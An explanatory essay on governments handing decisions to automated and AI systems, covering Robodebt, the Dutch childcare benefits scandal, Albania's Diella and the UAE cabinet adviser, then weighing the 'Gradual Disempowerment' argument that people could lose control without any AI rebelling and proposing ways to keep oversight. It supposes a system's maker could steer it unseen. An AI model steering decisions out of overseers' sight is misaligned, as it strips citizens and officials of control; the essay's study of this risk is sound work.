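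Under simplified rules, suppose a student's benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives A$500 each time. She then stops claiming and works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| During her 13 fortnights on benefits | True figures | Figures after averaging |
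|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Total "overpayment" | A$0 | A$5,200 |

Averaging would have been right if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But many people on benefits have irregular work, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation, and students' earnings are especially uneven because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter, he had warned about the averaging in 2017, although he could hardly believe then that the department was doing it.

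Before Robodebt, staff checked mismatches by hand, often by asking employers. Under the scheme, the student had to prove she did not owe the money, perhaps with payslips from a café job she had left five years earlier.

### Who could have stopped it

Many people could have intervened in the Robodebt scheme. In 2014 lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income did not comply with the law. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to cabinet, had allowed misleading advice about its legality to reach his colleagues. He rejects the finding. A compliance officer warned her superiors that the scheme was creating false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether averaging was lawful.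 The commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, but it also criticised that office and the Information Commissioner's (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, from the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2023).

Many tribunal decisions also went against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department did not appeal. An appeal could have led to a published ruling that helped everyone affected, but by accepting a loss it gave up only one debt.

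The public was heavily criticising the Robodebt scheme by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. That month the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had unlawfully claimed money from Deanna Amato. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business.

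The government repaid the money it had collected and settled a class action for A$112 million, then agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body that could monitor automated decisions, and referred some people for possible civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter (The Standard lists these among its key findings). In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left.

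Ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time in those four years. They had little reason to, because the scheme existed to save money and a false debt that someone paid looked like a saving. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. The Australian government could still set a goal and pursue it, but a recipient with a false debt could do very little about the goal or how the government pursued it.

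### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a computer model to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefit. The model was trained on earlier cases and used, among other facts, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with high scores went to officials, who could not see what had raised the score. In 2020 the country's data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

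The model selected whom to check, but much of the harm came from a rule that people applied afterwards. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €12,000 a year, with the state paying €10,000 and the mother owing the other €2,000. If she could prove she had paid only €1,800, the tax authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. The authority also stopped payments to groups of families because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud, regardless of the model's scores.

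In March 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated one such group unlawfully and should compensate the families. Managers did not act on it. The National Ombudsman urged compensation that August. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents, their lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws brought the facts out through persistent work. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict law.

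The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019, and the whole government resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March 2021 and stayed in office.

Neither system was better than a human expert, so neither case shows what would happen with one that was. An accurate system would have avoided Robodebt's mistake, but people failed for years to stop a calculation that an accountant could have disproved with one payslip. If a system were right 95% of the time, it would harm fewer people, but officials could more easily justify not believing them.

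### An AI "minister" in Albania

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a computer-generated woman, as a minister in charge of the government's purchases from private companies. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

Diella's ministerial post was symbolic, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18 (TechBriefly, 2025). The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. He has since said that he is not delegating government or final decisions to it (El País, *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, 2026). People therefore still sign the contracts. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would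 be the programmer.

Diella began as an assistant on the government's website. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes it as technically still a chatbot and cites an IT expert who says there is no public evidence that it has become an autonomous decision-maker. As a chatbot, it had reportedly handled more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents by November 2026 (24 Ore, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

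Its procurement job was still mostly a plan. In March 2026 Rama set 2027 as the target for finishing the reform (NOA's *Rama* (2026)). By May, experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had approved them, but the government had not yet built the system, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. Rama said in November that it would analyse risks, prepare documents and keep a file on each business, so that companies would no longer have to gather papers for every bid (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*).

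He also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that losing bidders would be able to check every page of the process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that this differed from the original idea. It's a better idea, since a losing company has the knowledge and the motive to find a mistake.

The agency that runs Diella also needs oversight, because the people who choose its data and buy its servers can take bribes even though the software cannot. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for senior officials at the agency during an investigation into alleged corruption, which reportedly concerns tenders for digital services. The allegations are not evidence of a fault in Diella itself.

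### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would have the same role on a ministerial council and on the boards of federal bodies and government companies. According to the Dubai Media Office, the system would support decisions and analyse them in real time. The human members still make and approve the decisions.

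Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* treats the system as deployed since January 2026. An earlier article in the same trade publication reported that trials with the cabinet had succeeded (Middle East AI News). None of these accounts gives an example of advice that ministers accepted or rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system has changed any decision.

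The government plans to go further. In April 2026 it renamed the ministerial council the AI and Development Council, which reviews policies and laws and makes recommendations to the cabinet (Dubai Media Office). The government wants AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors and operations within two years. In May the cabinet approved the list of services for the first phase (Dubai Media Office), but this doesn't show that the services work.

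Neither Albania nor the United Arab Emirates has given up final authority, so their cases can't show that people lose control when a government does. Albania was only starting to build the procurement system more than a year after it presented its AI minister. The Emirates may move faster, and its rulers don't have to win elections to stay in power.

### How states could come to need people less

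*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system rebels and no official decides to give up control. Applied to governments, the argument has five steps.

1. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need their work, taxes and cooperation. A state that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has a reason not to make their families hate it.
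2. AI systems that do this work weaken the need. If most tax comes from the profits of AI companies, the state has less reason to keep its citizens productive. If machines do the policing, no police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. Governments that keep people involved fall behind. Rival states may decide faster and run their offices more cheaply. Rulers also gain officials who do not build up their own power or object on grounds of conscience.
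4. Elections and parliaments survive, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.
5. Losses in one part of society spread to others. Companies that gain from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

Under this arrangement, the minister's successor in 2045 could still reject a phone ban. But her advisers might all use the same system, and she might never have turned down a recommendation before.

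The comparison with oil states is Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence for the second step. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their taxpayers, and many are less responsive to them. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. Pensioners also complicate the argument. They do little paid work, and in many countries they receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians seek their support because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these countries still need the pensioners' children, and there is no known example of a state that needs almost none of its citizens.

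Competition pushes people to hand over some kinds of decisions more than others. An army that waits for a human to approve each response to a missile may lose to one that doesn't. But a country gains no military advantage by banning phones in schools faster than its rivals, so a minister could take six months over the ban even if generals had only seconds to make their decisions. A finance ministry may still press her to replace her advisers with expert systems.

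Kulveit and colleagues also warn that solving one problem can create another. If AI systems take people's jobs, the state could tax companies and pay everyone an income. People would rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. They could still vote, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring them.

People who no longer steer the economy or government might still live well, or they might struggle to meet basic needs. The argument for the first, milder outcome needs fewer assumptions. The worse outcome would require voters to keep losing influence even after they had started to go hungry, when they would have every reason to use whatever power they still had.

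### Forgetting how to decide

A parliament can take back a decision only if somebody still knows how to make it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work once they believe machines will take it over, so the skill could disappear before the machines are ready. If the ministry stops hiring analysts who can design a trial of a phone ban, it will need about ten years to replace their experience.

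There is some early evidence from medicine that people lose skill after they start using AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients may explain part of the drop, but the drop is still surprisingly large for experienced doctors within months.

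A government may also come to depend on the system for the information it needs to judge the system. Suppose the system recommends a phone ban, analyses the inspectors' reports and estimates that 5% of pupils still use phones in lessons. If the true figure is 12%, the minister has no way to know. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people reviewing AI decisions may rely on more AI to do so. This helps only if the second system does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

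She could find this mistake easily. Observers with no connection to the system could watch 400 pupils picked at random. They would expect to see about 20 using phones if the system's figure of 5% was right, and about 48 if the true figure was 12%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. It is harder to check a claim that exam results would have been worse without the ban. The government would have to exempt some schools from the start, and people would have to remember why those schools were exempt.

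### Who controls the system

When officials and citizens lose control, somebody else may gain it. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe a gradual loss of control that nobody directs, but a prime minister who owned the only good system would be well placed to direct it. He could choose what the system optimises, see its advice before parliament did and withhold analyses he disliked. The company that built the system could do some of this without telling him.

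Human officials limit a leader's power by being slow, leaking documents and sometimes refusing orders. The Robodebt and Dutch cases show that this check often fails, but both scandals became public partly because insiders had written down what was wrong. If copies of one AI system replaced those officials, they would record only what their operator allowed.

Albania's government has announced 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which will record sessions, summarise debates that members missed and suggest replies. McCarthy Tétrault reports that the government expects them to be working by the end of 2026. The governing party has 83 of the 140 seats. If the assistants all go to its members, the party that already controls the government will also have the better-informed MPs.

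### Can people take decisions back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. He objects that the feedback in such scenarios always makes matters worse, as if no strikes, protests or new parties would arise while a society slid towards catastrophe. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventors may open a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI alone could cause sudden conflict before the AI arrives.

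Suppose people start by making every public decision and each year hand over 5% of those they still make. If they never take any back, their share falls to 21% after 30 years and keeps falling. If they also take back 5% of the delegated decisions each year, their share settles at half, and if they take back only 1%, it settles at 17%. The dispute is therefore largely about how often people reverse a handover, and whether they become less able to do so over time.

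Jedlička is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that pressures in the economy, culture and government would weaken each attempt, and they admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. Robodebt partly supports both sides. Resistance ended the scheme, but it took years and succeeded through courts, journalists and lawyers whose work machines had not yet taken over.

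A government can prepare to reverse a handover of decisions. The hypothetical benefits office, with its 100,000 claims a year, could have staff decide a random 5% of them without seeing the system's answer. At 25 minutes each, those 5,000 claims would take about 2,100 hours, a little more than one person's working year. The staff would keep their skill, and the office would learn how often they and the system disagreed. The expense is small, but a finance ministry will want to cut it in any year when nothing goes wrong.

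The office could also buy a second system from another company. Suppose each system gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, including 6 that both get wrong. Comparing their answers would reveal the 8 claims that only one system gets wrong, but not the 6 they both do. A second system is most useful when it has a different maker and different data. If both products are built on the same LLM, the second may add little.

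Slow adoption is another reason for hope, provided people use the time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will far outperform people at political forecasting, also argue that institutions take decades to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Albania's progress since 2025 fits this view. But a government in a hurry may adopt a bad system faster than a good one. Robodebt went from a budget proposal to a national scheme within about two years because it was cheap and crude.

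AI advice could also help the people who hold governments to account. An opposition member with two assistants could have an LLM read all 450 pages of Albania's specifications overnight and list the places where an official could change a bid. The student with the false debt could have pasted her letter into a chatbot and learned in a minute that her income had been averaged. Such help might have led to thousands more appeals in the first year, and the government would have found it harder to lose that many without the public noticing.

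Yet by 2017, lawyers, tribunal members and at least one professor had found the mistake in Robodebt. The scheme continued because they had no way to make the government answer. An LLM can write an excellent complaint, but a law has to set a deadline for the government's reply and let a judge rule on the complaint. If officials also use LLMs to write their refusals, both sides may write longer letters without settling more disputes.

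### What would tell the two views apart

A falling number of overrides would not settle the dispute. If a system improves, officials should overrule it less, and if they stop checking, they will also overrule it less. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much human influence remains, for example through the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. For governments, some of the more useful measures would be these:

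| What to measure | A sign that control is fading | A sign that it is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted mistakes | Officials catch fewer each year | They catch as many, even as real mistakes become rarer |
| Time from the first credible warning to a correction | Years, as with Robodebt | Weeks, including for small groups of victims |
| A month without the system | The office stops working | It works more slowly and makes sensible decisions |
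| A change of goals by parliament | The recommendations hardly change | They change in the way parliament intended |
| Evidence on the system's results | It comes from the system or its maker | Outsiders collect and analyse their own |
| The state's income | Less comes from people's work, and public services start to ignore them | Less comes from people's work, but voters still get what they vote for |

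The last row comes closest to testing Kulveit and colleagues' central claim, but would take the longest. Researchers would need to compare countries where AI profits replace taxes on wages at different speeds, and separate the effect from everything else that makes governments unresponsive to their citizens. The results might arrive after the countries most dependent on AI profits had lost the ability to act on them.

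The other tests could start now, and they need a baseline from when people still made the decisions. For example, a ministry that wants to know in 2040 whether its officials have become worse at catching mistakes has to measure how many they catch today.
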